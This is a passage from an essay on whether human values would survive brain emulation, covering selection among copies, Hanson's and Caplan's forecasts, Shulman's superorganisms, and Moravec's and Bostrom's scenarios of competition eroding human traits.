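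Schroeter and colleagues suggest that a first offence in middle age may be an early sign of dementia. This makes sense only if healthy adults rarely start committing crimes that late, so it is some evidence that moral conduct is fairly stable through adult life. The evidence is indirect because jobs, families and fear of the police also keep people's conduct steady.

Human values seem to survive many kinds of brain damage, though a few kinds can change them. That counts against the strongest version of premise 4, which holds that any departure from the original brain would put values at risk. But an emulated mind might be less robust than an injured person. After a stroke, the surviving cells still learn normally, so the processes that formed the patient's remaining attachments continue to renew them. An emulation with the wrong learning rules would lack those processes.

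### Correlated response

Improving an emulated mind could change its values even if the model were perfect. Breeders have long known that selecting animals for one trait also moves any trait linked to it, an effect called a correlated response. The search over copies described earlier would have the same effect if it selected the ablest copy in each round. In the simplest case, where a copy passes on all of its traits, the expected shift in a value is

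Δ*V* = *r* × Δ*A*

Here Δ*A* is the gain in ability, *r* is the correlation between the ability and the value among the copies, and both changes are in standard deviations. With a gain of 3 and a correlation of only 0.1, the value shifts by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 standard deviations per round. The winner would be expected to hold the value more strongly than about 62 per cent of the copies in that round. Ten rounds would shift the value by 3 standard deviations, beyond its strength in nearly all the first-round copies. With a correlation of −0.1, the value would weaken at the same rate.

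In any one round, luck would matter more than the correlation, because the winner's strength of feeling would still vary by about one standard deviation either way. But these chance differences partly cancel out over many rounds. After 100 rounds, their typical combined effect is only about 10 standard deviations, while the shift from the correlation reaches 30.

These numbers hold only if each round of edits produces new differences in both traits, with the same correlation between them, and the differences last. If copies score badly and care less about other people only because they are tired, the correlation will disappear when they rest. The standard deviations are again those among copies of one person, so if copies varied a tenth as much as people do, the shift of 30 standard deviations would be 3 on the human scale, which is still very large. The numbers also depend on nobody checking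 the value, since an experimenter who could measure it might reject any copy in which it had changed.

Nobody knows how large such correlations would be, but dopamine could plausibly produce some of them. Linssen and Koene note that the enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and that more available dopamine there is associated with better working memory. A blind search for copies with better memory might therefore favour those with stronger dopamine signalling. If some of the edits strengthened it throughout the brain, the selected copies might also share some of the Parkinson's patients' compulsions. Edits confined to the prefrontal cortex might avoid this, but a search that scored only memory would not favour them for doing so.

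### Bodies and surroundings

So far the discussion has treated values as something in the brain. The cognitive scientist Philip Rubin (not the critic of transhumanism mentioned earlier) thinks this leaves out too much. In a 2012 reply to Koene, he asked how anyone would emulate a chair. A person sits on it, a mouse may shelter under it, and an elephant may crush it, so a description of the chair depends on who is using it. He argued that brains are harder still, and that people who hope to build one tend to concentrate on neurons or on consciousness and neglect what lies between, including meaning, emotion, culture and the body.

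Rubin also argued that engineers need to know what a brain is for before they can reverse-engineer it. Hanson's plan to copy the parts without understanding the whole avoids some of that difficulty. A scan of an adult would also capture how decades of family life, language and culture had shaped the brain, so an emulation of someone who learned loyalty in a particular village would keep that loyalty.

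Preserving a person's values after emulation is the harder problem. Hunger, fatigue, sexual desire and fear depend on signals from the body, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation would have to include the body. An emulated mind that never needed food or feared injury might gradually lose interest in much of what hunger and fear had taught it to care about. Linssen and Koene, who favour emulation, also think that personality, needs, desires and goals could shift simply because a person had left their biological body.

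They see this as a reason to test an emulated mind as soon as it starts running, before new experiences confuse the comparison with the original. That would catch many faults in the wiring but almost none in the learning rules, which take time to have any effect. If the mind's convictions had changed after a year, it would be hard to tell whether the model was defective or the person had reacted as anyone would to such a strange new life. The original might accept changes caused by the new life, much as emigrants accept that a new country will change them, but would have no reason to accept changes caused by a defect.

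### Whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind

If values depended on their own part of the brain, someone editing an emulation could protect that part and improve everything else. Clinical evidence gives this idea some support. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can lose much of their guilt but keep their intelligence, while people with Alzheimer's can lose their memory but keep their aversion to harm. Caring about others and thinking clearly must therefore depend on partly different brain systems.

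But the brain systems that support caring also have other functions. *How does morality work in the brain?* describes how the frontal regions active during moral judgement also handle emotion, reward and punishment. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* adds that moral judgement involves the body as well as the frontal lobes. Healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to a dilemma are less willing to endorse harm, and patients with vmPFC damage show no such reaction before they endorse it. An editor who locked all of these systems would also lock much of the mind's ability to learn from success and failure.

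A person can know what is right without caring about it. Koenigs's patients still knew the rules. An emulated mind with a similar fault could answer every question about ethics correctly and repeat its original's convictions word for word, so a questionnaire would not reveal that it had stopped acting on them. The handle-squeezing test might, because it requires effort to help someone else.

A mind also has to understand things to value them. A mother's love for her daughter depends on recognising her, remembering her childhood and guessing what would hurt her. Someone editing the mother's brain could probably improve her arithmetic without affecting any of this. But if they greatly improved her ability to read other people's feelings, she might discover that her daughter had resented her for years, and her love might change.

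## How selection among copies would change values

Copying can change a population's values without the kind of brain editing that changed the mother's love. The ten workaholics, for example, copied themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. Hanson thinks ordinary competition for wages would be enough to cause such a shift.

### One lawyer becomes a profession

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy will start with little more than her skills. She might reasonably agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover the least she could bear to live on. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start out owing the price of its own hardware.

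Each new copy of an emulated lawyer pushes wages down slightly. Most minds stop copying themselves once the pay no longer seems worth it, but those who would accept less carry on. Copying ends when wages fall to roughly the lowest amount that any capable lawyer will accept. By then, copies of the lawyer who will accept that wage make up a large share of all contract lawyers, and many of the others have lost their jobs. Even if nearly everyone finds such copying repugnant, a few willing minds are enough to cause this, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The same can happen in trades that no emulated mind has practised, since a mind could borrow money, learn the trade and then copy itself.

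Human parents can't do this, because a child takes about 20 years to raise and train, while a copy can start work at once. The limits on reproduction would therefore be economic and political: how fast factories can build hardware, who will lend the money, and who will try to stop the copying. As in the search over edited copies, almost all of the difference between two lineages would be heritable.

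### Half the population in 20 weeks

Suppose that only one emulated mind in a million is willing to copy itself at the going wage. Its lineage doubles every week, and the other 999,999 minds make no copies. After *t* weeks the lineage's share of the population is

2*ᵗ* / (2*ᵗ* + 999,999)

The lineage remains a tiny share of the population for the first three months. It makes up 0.1 per cent after 10 weeks, 3 per cent after 15, 51 per cent after 20 and 94 per cent after 24. Anyone who surveyed the population's values in week 15 would probably be reassured by the results.

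More generally, if the lineage starts as a small fraction *p*₀ of the population and doubles every *d* weeks, while everyone else doubles every *D* weeks, it reaches half the population after about

log₂(1/*p*₀) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

weeks. The starting fraction matters surprisingly little, because a lineage a thousand times rarer needs only ten more doublings. The difference in growth rates matters a great deal.

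| Change to the assumptions | Time for willing copiers to reach half the population |
|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks |
| The lineage starts as one mind in a billion | 30 weeks |
| Everyone else doubles every two weeks | 40 weeks |
| Everyone else doubles every eight days | About 3 years |
| The lineage doubles every two years | 40 years |
| One new copy in ten turns out to be unwilling to copy itself | 22 weeks |
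| Half of all new copies turn out to be unwilling | Never |

In the last case the lineage still takes over, but half its members have stopped copying, so the willing ones approach but never reach 50 per cent of the population. Members could easily stop, because a person who agreed to poverty in principle may feel differently on waking up poor and in debt.

The example also assumes that enough computers would be available. At 20,000 chips each, a million emulated minds would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, and the lineage would need another 20 billion by week 20. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed Hanson's later book for Econlib (2016), finds even a monthly doubling of the economy fantastical. He points to zoning rules, scarce natural resources, and delays when emulated minds are bad at a crucial task and biological people have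 to do it instead.

A shortage of hardware would slow the lineage's growth, but it wouldn't necessarily stop selection. If computers go to whoever pays most, the willing minds can expand by outbidding everyone else. If instead every mind has a secure right to its own hardware, and there is room for 1.1 million minds in total, the lineage stops growing at about 100,000 members, or 9 per cent of the population.

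### Death, leisure and children

Hanson expects selection to favour, at first, capable people who think life is worth living even when it is hard. Over many rounds of copying, it should favour whatever earns a lineage the greatest long-term return, since money buys copies. A mind that is reluctant to copy itself would lose ground, and a mind that copies itself wildly for company would eventually lose ground too, because its copies wouldn't earn enough to keep the lineage growing. A holiday that restores a tired worker is a good investment, but a mind that takes a longer holiday for pleasure has less to spend on copies.

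Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to make and run and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. If it fails, it runs out of money and loses its hardware. A lineage that made 100 such copies, with independent chances of success, would spend $100,000 and earn $200,000 on average, but about 90 of the copies would end. Many people would refuse to gamble with their lives this way. Others might see ending as like being too drunk at a party to remember it later, and Hanson expects their attitude to spread. He does not expect recklessness to spread, because a lineage that keeps staking everything on single bets will eventually lose everything.

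He thinks the wish for children would probably be the hardest to change because it is so deeply ingrained. But early emulation technology could hardly create a baby's brain or model its development, and even later a child would need years of expensive care, while a trained adult would be available immediately. If he is right, selection among copies would work against a desire that biological evolution has long favoured.

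Hanson also describes what would slow or stop the process. New workers have to learn each job, mostly from colleagues, and a million similar minds may run short of ideas in creative work. Wages can't fall so low that poor living conditions make workers too unproductive to afford even those conditions. Selection can spread only attitudes that somebody already has, so once the most extreme of the original minds have taken over, further change depends on how far their copies' values shift with age or hardship.

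Investors could speed up this selection by lending to people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Copies may also supply some of the variety in values. Hanson says that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and he expects a mind with a million siblings to try even harder to be different. He mentions drugs and torture as crude ways to alter values further, and notes that saved states would allow repeated attempts from the same starting point. He does not advocate these methods and suspects that ordinary people vary enough to make them unnecessary.

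### Hughes's case for changing the rules

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked this scenario in a 2004 book, and he and Hanson argued about it in a 2006 email exchange that appeared in print in 2007. Hughes objected less to the economics than to the assumption that governments would not intervene. In his view, the scenario would weed out anyone who might want a union or a minimum wage and keep only those willing to work for subsistence wages.

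He replied that societies can decide what selection favours. Laws that sent children to school instead of the factory made large families less profitable, and similar laws could make copying less profitable. He suggested capping the working week at 50 hours, banning drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and reserving 30 per cent of every emulated mind's computing time for its own enrichment. He also supported limits on copying, arguing that only people who already exist have rights, so a limit would not wrong the copies it prevented.

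Hanson answered that he was forecasting what would happen with little regulation, the usual starting point for economists, not recommending it. He also doubted that the rules could be enforced. If an emulated mind costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, a business with 10,000 employees has an annual wage bill of $1 million. Its owner could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. Preventing this might require inspecting every computer in the world powerful enough to run a mind. Hughes agreed that it would take global governance.

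By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether the policing would be worth it. Hughes thought a democracy could debate how much surveillance to accept. Hanson thought that a copy with a life worth living was a good thing, and that preventing billions of them would therefore be a large moral loss. Neither showed how well enforcement would work, which determines whether the lineage in the example doubles every week or hardly grows.

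Even perfect enforcement would leave some selection in place. Hanson argues in a 2021 post, *On Evolved Values*, that if a government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at winning its approval. Reserving time for enrichment would keep minds that love music from being outcompeted by those that work every hour, but minds that used the time to win over officials might do better than either.

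### What *The Age of Em* keeps and changes

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) keeps the core of the 1994 argument. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have become competing emulated minds and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments. In his scenario, children are rare, and most minds are temporary copies that do a short task and then end. They think of this as a part of their lives they will not remember.

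In 1994 the winners were distinguished above all by accepting low pay, but in the book they are also extraordinarily able, on a level with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. According to a passage that Econlib reprinted, when anyone can copy the best lawyer as cheaply as an average one, skill no longer earns extra pay, so employers have no reason to hire the average one. About 1,000 lineages, which Hanson calls clans, earn most of the wages. Their members tend to be smart, conscientious, religious and married, and they may work 12 hours a day.

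Hanson also predicts a change of values that does not depend on selection. He thinks people adopted farmers' values because they were poor and under pressure, and have been drifting back towards foragers' values as they grew rich. He expects poor emulated minds to return to farmers' values, with more respect for honour, order, hierarchy and work, and less interest in travel, leisure and variety. Caplan disputes the link between wealth and politics, arguing that rich people and societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. If Hanson is right, even a lineage that faced no competition would change its values when its wages fell.

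All this could happen in little calendar time. Hanson roughly estimates that the whole era would last a year or two. The typical working mind in the book runs 1,000 times faster than a human, so it would experience one or two thousand years in that time. At five times human speed, which looks feasible with present hardware, it would experience five to ten years.

### Who does the choosing

Both of Hanson's accounts mostly assume that emulated minds decide for themselves whether to copy. Caplan (2016) thinks their owners will decide. He argues that biological people will initially control which brains they copy and where the copies wake up. Most won't regard the copies as human, and self-interest will lead them to choose docile workers. An owner can make a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, measure their performance, and then threaten every later copy with pain if it does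 worse. Caplan expects that most emulated minds will eventually be effectively slaves with little human personality. He also doubts that they would be conscious, so the prospect doesn't trouble him much.

Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that competition would select the most productive workers, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He searched productivity research for his book and found nothing to suggest that docile workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Elsewhere he adds that slaves would bring little profit when free minds work for barely more than their running costs.

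The evidence about modern jobs comes from people who can resign, so it is weaker evidence about minds that can't. Caplan argues that employers don't use pain today because their staff would leave, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard in fear of execution. But fast minds would be difficult to supervise closely. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. It seems hard to run a complicated business by fear with such infrequent checks.

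Which of these forecasts is right matters a great deal for human values. Hanson's population would be driven and ambitious, and would probably govern itself. Caplan's would be obedient, so its owners' values would shape the world more than its own. Neither population's mix of values would resemble that of the people alive when the copying began.

### How superorganisms could arise

Shulman argues that selection would go further and favour superorganisms, groups of related emulated minds whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Much of their advantage comes from members not resisting deletion, which makes it much easier to use a fresh copy for every short job or test thousands of altered copies.

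People who would accept this may already exist. Some believe that they survive as long as somebody psychologically similar does, so they may not mind being replaced by a copy made the night before. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so millions of times if another copy could take up her projects and commitments. Selfish minds also have a reason to want less selfish copies. If a mind makes two copies and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other, since otherwise they may fight over what it leaves them.

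Competition would price out minds that refuse deletion. Suppose a computer rents for $10 a day, and such a mind produces 10 units of work on it while a superorganism produces 20. If competing superorganisms drive the price of work down to their own costs, a unit sells for 50 cents. The independent mind then earns $5 a day and can't pay its rent. In a perfectly competitive market, even a small productivity advantage would have this effect, though the shortfall would be smaller.

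A country could outlaw the practice, but Shulman expects less scrupulous countries to grow faster and gain military power. He imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. Self-concerned people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it much like its routine deletions, because it could use the spoils to build new hardware and fill it with copies. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton (a world order with one decision-making power at the top) controlled the competition. Superorganisms would also make a singleton easier to create, since a government could staff its entire army and police with copies that share the same loyalties.

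In his reply, the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson starts from what evolution has produced so far. The parts of one brain share values closely, teams and firms less so, and species and nations much less. Large-scale coordination seems to take a lot of resources, and shared values are only one way to achieve it. They don't guarantee good coordination, and people routinely trade successfully without wanting the same things.

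He also expects uniformity to reduce innovation. Suppose a lineage keeps one master version and allows only short-lived copies of it. Copies that work as surgeons, engineers and salespeople each learn something useful, but there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into a single mind. The master version that is best on average could then be worse at each job than a specialist in that job. Breeding for more loyalty could also make minds less agile, because genetic and cultural evolution have already been fitting people into loyal teams for a very long time.

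He thinks contracts could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Before a copy starts, a mind could agree that the copy will get certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay its way. Emulated minds need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and applying the same rights within a lineage would cost little more. He accepts that teams of identical workers would coordinate more easily. Organisations would therefore likely be somewhat larger than today's, but this is no reason to expect one to encompass the world.

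This answer is good on scale but weaker on war, because no contract between two hostile powers deters an attacker who doesn't mind losing 90 per cent of its people. *The Age of Em* suggests, though, that even minds unafraid of death would fear the destruction. The contracts also work best with minds that end peacefully when the money runs out, and Hanson concedes that there would be some selection for such people. He thinks ending peacefully would take far less than devotion to a superorganism. Still, his alternative and Shulman's superorganism both favour people who don't much mind being deleted.

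### Could selection run out?

Suppose a lineage loves music and spends an eighth of its surplus income on it, while a rival spends all of its surplus on copies and doubles every seven days. If growth is proportional to what each lineage reinvests, the music lovers double every eight days. As the table above shows, the rival can then grow from one mind in a million to half the population in about three years.

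But the music lovers could put off the concerts, reinvest everything now to grow as fast as the rival, and listen to music once the competition is over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves, so selection can't easily favor one goal over the other.

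Christiano argues that selection has favoured narrower drives so far because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't pass on their values intact. Once minds can do both, selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the next century put more effort into shaping it. He expects concern for one's own near future to die out gradually. Since many of people's long-term aims today are altruistic, he thinks the future may well be more altruistic than the present.

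In 2012, Shulman compared a civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy people to one that only wants to spread. Probes that can settle distant galaxies must already carry enormous amounts of information, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey adds almost nothing to the load. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race to settle them eventually ends, and the first civilisation can then use the resources it has gathered to create happy lives. Hanson agreed that this could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

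That answer helps less with emulated minds because they are people, and an accurate copy inherits its original's impatience along with its values. A mind that lives like a workaholic for a century so it can enjoy music later may no longer want the music by then, unless it regularly returns to a saved state.

Timing is another difficulty. One of Christiano's readers objected that values might change before anyone built minds that plan well and keep their aims, and that such minds might be too inefficient to compete. Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, though he thought it more likely than not that people would manage it. In the doubling example, one unusual lineage takes over in 20 weeks. If it takes over before such minds exist, patience will preserve its aims rather than humanity's.

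In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts nearly the opposite of Christiano. He thinks descendants, biological or artificial, will eventually know that they simply value having more descendants, because such a plain goal is easier to apply in unfamiliar conditions than a complicated set of inherited desires. The two kinds of mind would behave almost identically while the competition lasts, but differ once Christiano's patient lineage decides it has waited long enough and starts spending its resources on the other things it values. It can do so indefinitely if it can defend what it holds, but if others can seize its hardware, the lineages that never stop growing will win. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists a strong advantage for defenders as one of three conditions that could let people ignore competitive pressure, alongside a world government and firm cooperation between states.

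### Which limits emulation would escape

Emulation would loosen evolution's limit on speed more than its other two limits. Haldane's cost of selection would still apply, since a lineage can take over only if others fail to multiply. But by Nei and Felsenstein's formula, a trait that starts at one in a million takes 145 generations to spread if each individual can spare 1.1 offspring, and only 20 if each can spare two, as in the earlier doubling example. If a mind could make 1,000 copies at a time, it would take only two generations. Generations would also be shorter, lasting as long as it takes to buy a computer.

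Unlike sexual reproduction, copying alone can't combine traits from different lineages. Hanson notes in passing that evolution among emulations would be asexual. If one human family were unusually patient and another unusually skilled, they could combine those traits through marriage. Until someone learns to merge or edit minds, emulated lineages with those traits can only compete. Selection among unedited copies can make a rare human type common, but it can't produce a kind of mind that no human has ever had, beyond the changes that learning and hardship can make to an existing mind.

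Emulation would not by itself remove the limit on target, because selection would still favour whatever leaves more descendants. Assadi's historical example is farming, which left early farmers hungrier and sicker than foragers. It spread anyway because farmed land fed more people, who tended to win fights over territory. This took thousands of years, and most of the people involved could not have seen where it was leading. Emulated minds might recognise such a change early and calculate when a lineage would outnumber them, but they would still need some way to stop it.

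## How competition could strip away human mental traits

The winners of Hanson's competition would still be people. Moravec thought competition could also produce minds that were no longer people, because even those who wanted to stay human would edit themselves to earn a living.

### The diving suit

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines that machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Emulated humans share it with AI programs that are at least as clever. Everyone sells work and buys memory and computing time. A mind that earns too little shrinks, disappears or merges with others, much as companies do.

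Emulated humans start at a disadvantage because they need bodies. Someone floating in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so an emulated human needs a simulated body and surroundings. Its work then has to take forms that a body could see or handle. Accounts might appear as gold coins, data as books, and other programs as animals or demons. The mind has to turn the coins back into numbers to do any accounting. A chess program, by contrast, works directly on positions and moves without seeing a board. Moravec compares the human among such programs to a person in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

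A few humans might make a living from human-flavoured art. The rest would be tempted to streamline themselves:

1. They drop the simulated body, along with the parts of the mind that interpret its senses. Simpler programs supply roughly the same experience, but only the details that the mind would notice.
2. They are still slower than the AIs, so they buy programs from them to replace some of their innermost mental processes.
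3. They keep buying until nothing in their thinking comes from having had a body.

Moravec expects the result to think with wonderful clarity, but he says it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Suppose an emulated accountant earns $100 a day and pays $90 of it for hardware. A new mental part raises output by 20 per cent, but it replaces the circuits that let her enjoy food. The first accountants to install it earn $120 a day. As others follow, the price of accounting falls by a sixth, and anyone without the part earns about $83 a day, which doesn't cover the hardware. Once all the remaining accountants have it, they earn $100 again, so they are no richer than before and can no longer enjoy food.

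Moravec's first step, dropping the simulated body and its surroundings, would probably save less than he thought. He estimated that a brain would take under 10¹⁵ bits and guessed that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times more, so dropping them would save 99.9 per cent of the storage. But the synapses of an emulated brain take about 2.7 million gigabytes, while a modern video game stores a large landscape in a few hundred. Even if a convincing body and office took a hundred times as much as the game, they would add only about 1 per cent, and many minds could share the office. Most of the saving would have to come from cutting the brain itself. A lot could be cut, since much of the human cortex handles sight and people blind from birth practise law and write software, but nobody has shown that a person could work without any senses at all.

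### Nobody home, or nobody resting

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes two ways this kind of competition could end. He offers them as reasons to doubt that evolution, left alone, will keep producing things we value, and doesn't predict that either will happen.

He calls the first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. Neuroscientists learn to isolate the modules of emulated minds and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and so earn more. Minds begin to see little reason to know arithmetic when they can rent it by the minute, or to struggle for words when they can hire a professional language module. Eventually they hire executive modules to scan their goals and manage their lives. Some minds keep doing their own thinking as a hobby, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that outsource.

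Competition may eventually leave no one who is conscious. Bostrom points out that a multinational company is highly complex, yet we don't usually think it feels anything beyond what its staff feel. Nor do we think a surgeon wrongs the piece of brain she removes to cure someone's epilepsy. A network of rented modules might be like a company with no staff, with each module too small to be a conscious being. The network could be rich and technologically advanced without containing anyone who benefits.

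Chalmers's argument that Dave's experience would survive the gradual replacement of his neurons doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. A mind buys a language module because the module works differently from what it replaces.

Human aims might outlast the minds that held them. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine minds that share memories so freely that only their core preferences distinguish them. If such a mind outsourced its functions to separate modules, its goals could persist as instructions that the modules carry out, much as a charitable trust can protect a forest long after its founder has died, without feeling anything for the forest. That might satisfy someone who wanted the forest to survive, but not someone who wanted there to be people who loved it.

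In Bostrom's second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose most of what people do for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, playing games, raising children and talking with friends. These activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not give future minds the same advantage. Perhaps the fittest minds will spend all their time on dull, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

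Such workers need not be miserable. Assadi lists both more joy in work and more fear of doing it badly among the traits that competition might favour in digital minds, and presumably it would favour whichever produced more work for the money. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, one participant argued that poor emulated minds would still have no pain, hunger or sickness unless they wanted them, and could live in surroundings we would find luxurious. Another replied that they could have the luxury only as long as it didn't distract them.

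The second scenario also needs much less technology than outsourcing, which requires modules that fit together. An editor could produce tireless workers by turning down a few desires. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, notes that people already chew coca leaves to help them work and that the mathematician Paul Erdős relied on amphetamines. In an emulated mind, an editor could reset the chemical changes that cause drug tolerance. If edits this crude are enough, this scenario could arrive decades before anyone can rent out a language module.

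### Two senses of being outcompeted

Minds that keep their hobbies could lose in two senses. They might run out of resources and die out, as a species does when a rival takes over its niche. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

If a million hobbyists keep their numbers constant while a million tireless workers double every year, the hobbyists will be one mind in 1,025 after ten years and about one in a million after 20. Bostrom regards this outcome as a disaster even though nobody has taken anything from the hobbyists, because the workers use up matter, space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Hanson is more relaxed in *On Evolved Values*, where he says that people may reasonably pursue their current values but must accept that those who put reproduction first will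 make up more and more of the future.

How bad the second sense is depends on what the hobbyists want. They have lost very little if they mainly want to go on playing the violin, but if they want a say in how the world is run, one vote in a million is hardly better for that purpose than extinction.

### Whether people come in the right size

Both scenarios assume that a humanlike mind is not the most efficient kind, though Bostrom admits that it might be. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both may have to fit the module that makes decisions. If so, the best unit for many jobs would be a set of abilities about as broad as one person's. But Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this, because brains evolved without being able to copy modules or send large amounts of data to one another, and the best design could be quite different once both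 are possible.

Sotala and Valpola give an example that counts against outsourcing. A phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics, but only someone who knows both subjects deeply would notice. An economist who rents a physics module won't find the connection, because he doesn't know to look for it. He would have to merge with a physicist, so that each could draw on everything the other knew. This suggests that splitting minds into small rented modules could be inefficient, at least for creative work. But the merged pair would be larger than a human mind, so the example doesn't suggest that human size is best. Minds that didn't care about keeping a separate identity would merge most readily, so competition could reduce individuality even if it left every mental faculty intact.

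It is also hard to tell which traits an emulated worker could lose without becoming worse at its job. Commenters on Overcoming Bias' *Can Human-Like Software Win?* disagreed. One expected an emulated programmer to lose sexual desire and any concern for personal glory, because computing power is scarce and every circuit costs money. Another asked why competition would remove speech and higher thought, which firms find valuable today. Ambition seems to me worth keeping, since many people do their best work hoping others will admire it. Sexual desire is a more plausible trait to remove, but it may share circuits with other motives that a good worker needs.

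Researchers could partly test whether competition would strip away human traits by weakening one drive at a time in copies of an emulated mind. They could then measure the quality of the copies' work over several years, including work that nobody had specified in advance. If the copies kept up with the original on routine tasks but fell behind on new ones, competition would still threaten human traits in emulations that do routine work, but not in those that do inventive work.

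### Whether the parts would fit

Outsourcing also works only if somebody can standardise the parts of a mind. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an email exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) doubts that this would be easy. He compares the task to receiving dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, without the source code, and having to work out from them how to build one general system. Programmers often try to tidy up old software, with only limited success.

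Smigrodzki replied that a brain is a different sort of software, which organises itself from a small number of principles. As evidence he cited brain implants, which can move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one fact doesn't make the brain any more modular than most software, and he seems right. An implant that reads out an intended movement needs relatively few signals, while the two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres.

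There is better evidence that brains can learn to use unfamiliar parts. Sotala and Valpola describe experiments on kittens in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the brain region that normally handles hearing. That region began to represent what the animals saw. Adult humans have learned to see through a device that stimulates the tongue. But this flexibility declines with age. An adult who loses the brain area for colour stays colour-blind, while a young child probably would not. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate an artificial extension.

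Their solution is a standard interface that each mind would learn once, like a shared language, and could then use to connect to strangers immediately. With copying, this would take much less training than they suggest, because one member of a lineage could spend three years learning the interface and every later copy would start out fluent.

Sellers might not need to cut modules out of anyone's brain, because they could design modules to follow a published standard from the start. Overcoming Bias' *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?* observes that designed systems tend to work with a wider range of other systems than those that developed in place. The difficulty would then be connecting a module to the buyer's brain, which was not designed to fit any standard.

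An informative test would connect a region from one emulated mouse's brain to the brain of another, and measure how long it took before the combined brain could navigate a maze as well as an ordinary mouse. If it took only a few days, Bostrom's market in mental modules would look realistic. If the combined brain never caught up, minds might have to stay whole, whatever the price of computing.

### Art and play as signals

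Evolutionary disequilibrium can't explain all of people's apparently useless activities, because our Pleistocene ancestors did many of them too. These activities may be signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, and perhaps only a quick mind can be funny. Competition might then preserve wit and music, because minds that displayed them would win better partners and contracts.

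Bostrom has three doubts about this. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulated minds can reproduce without mates. Second, better ways of proving quality may replace display, just as professional lenders already look at an applicant's bank statements rather than their watch. Third, the displays that survive might have no value in themselves, like the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

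The doubt about mates is the weakest of the three, because people also show off to allies, rivals and customers. The doubt about better proof is much stronger for emulated minds than for us, because an employer could give a copy of a lawyer a day's work and look at the results instead of guessing her ability from her conversation.

Yet people sometimes keep showing off even when others can inspect them. Firms that publish audited accounts still build impressive headquarters, although Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* mentions that this is a good time to sell their shares. Such display may last only among those who can afford to waste money.

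### Who could afford to stay human

The accountant had to give up enjoying food because she lived on her wages. If she had owned enough shares, she could have retired and kept enjoying it. *Superintelligence 18* makes this point about biological humans, who could do well if they own some capital, keep most of it safe and don't multiply too fast. The same applies to an emulated mind that prefers to stay as it is. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that he expects biological humans to live alongside emulated ones much as retirees now live alongside workers, with the same laws and banks.

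How long an owner can withstand competition depends partly on the gap between investment returns and economic growth. If investments return 5 per cent a year and the economy grows by 3, she can spend 2 per cent of her wealth every year and keep her share of total wealth. If she spends all 5 per cent, she stays as rich as before, but her share halves about every 23 years. If the economy doubled every month while her wealth stayed constant, her share would fall below a thousandth of its original size within ten months. She could therefore be outcompeted in Bostrom's second sense and still live very comfortably. Keeping her share would get harder if Christiano's patient investors owned most of the world, because their saving would push returns down towards the growth rate and leave her little to spend.

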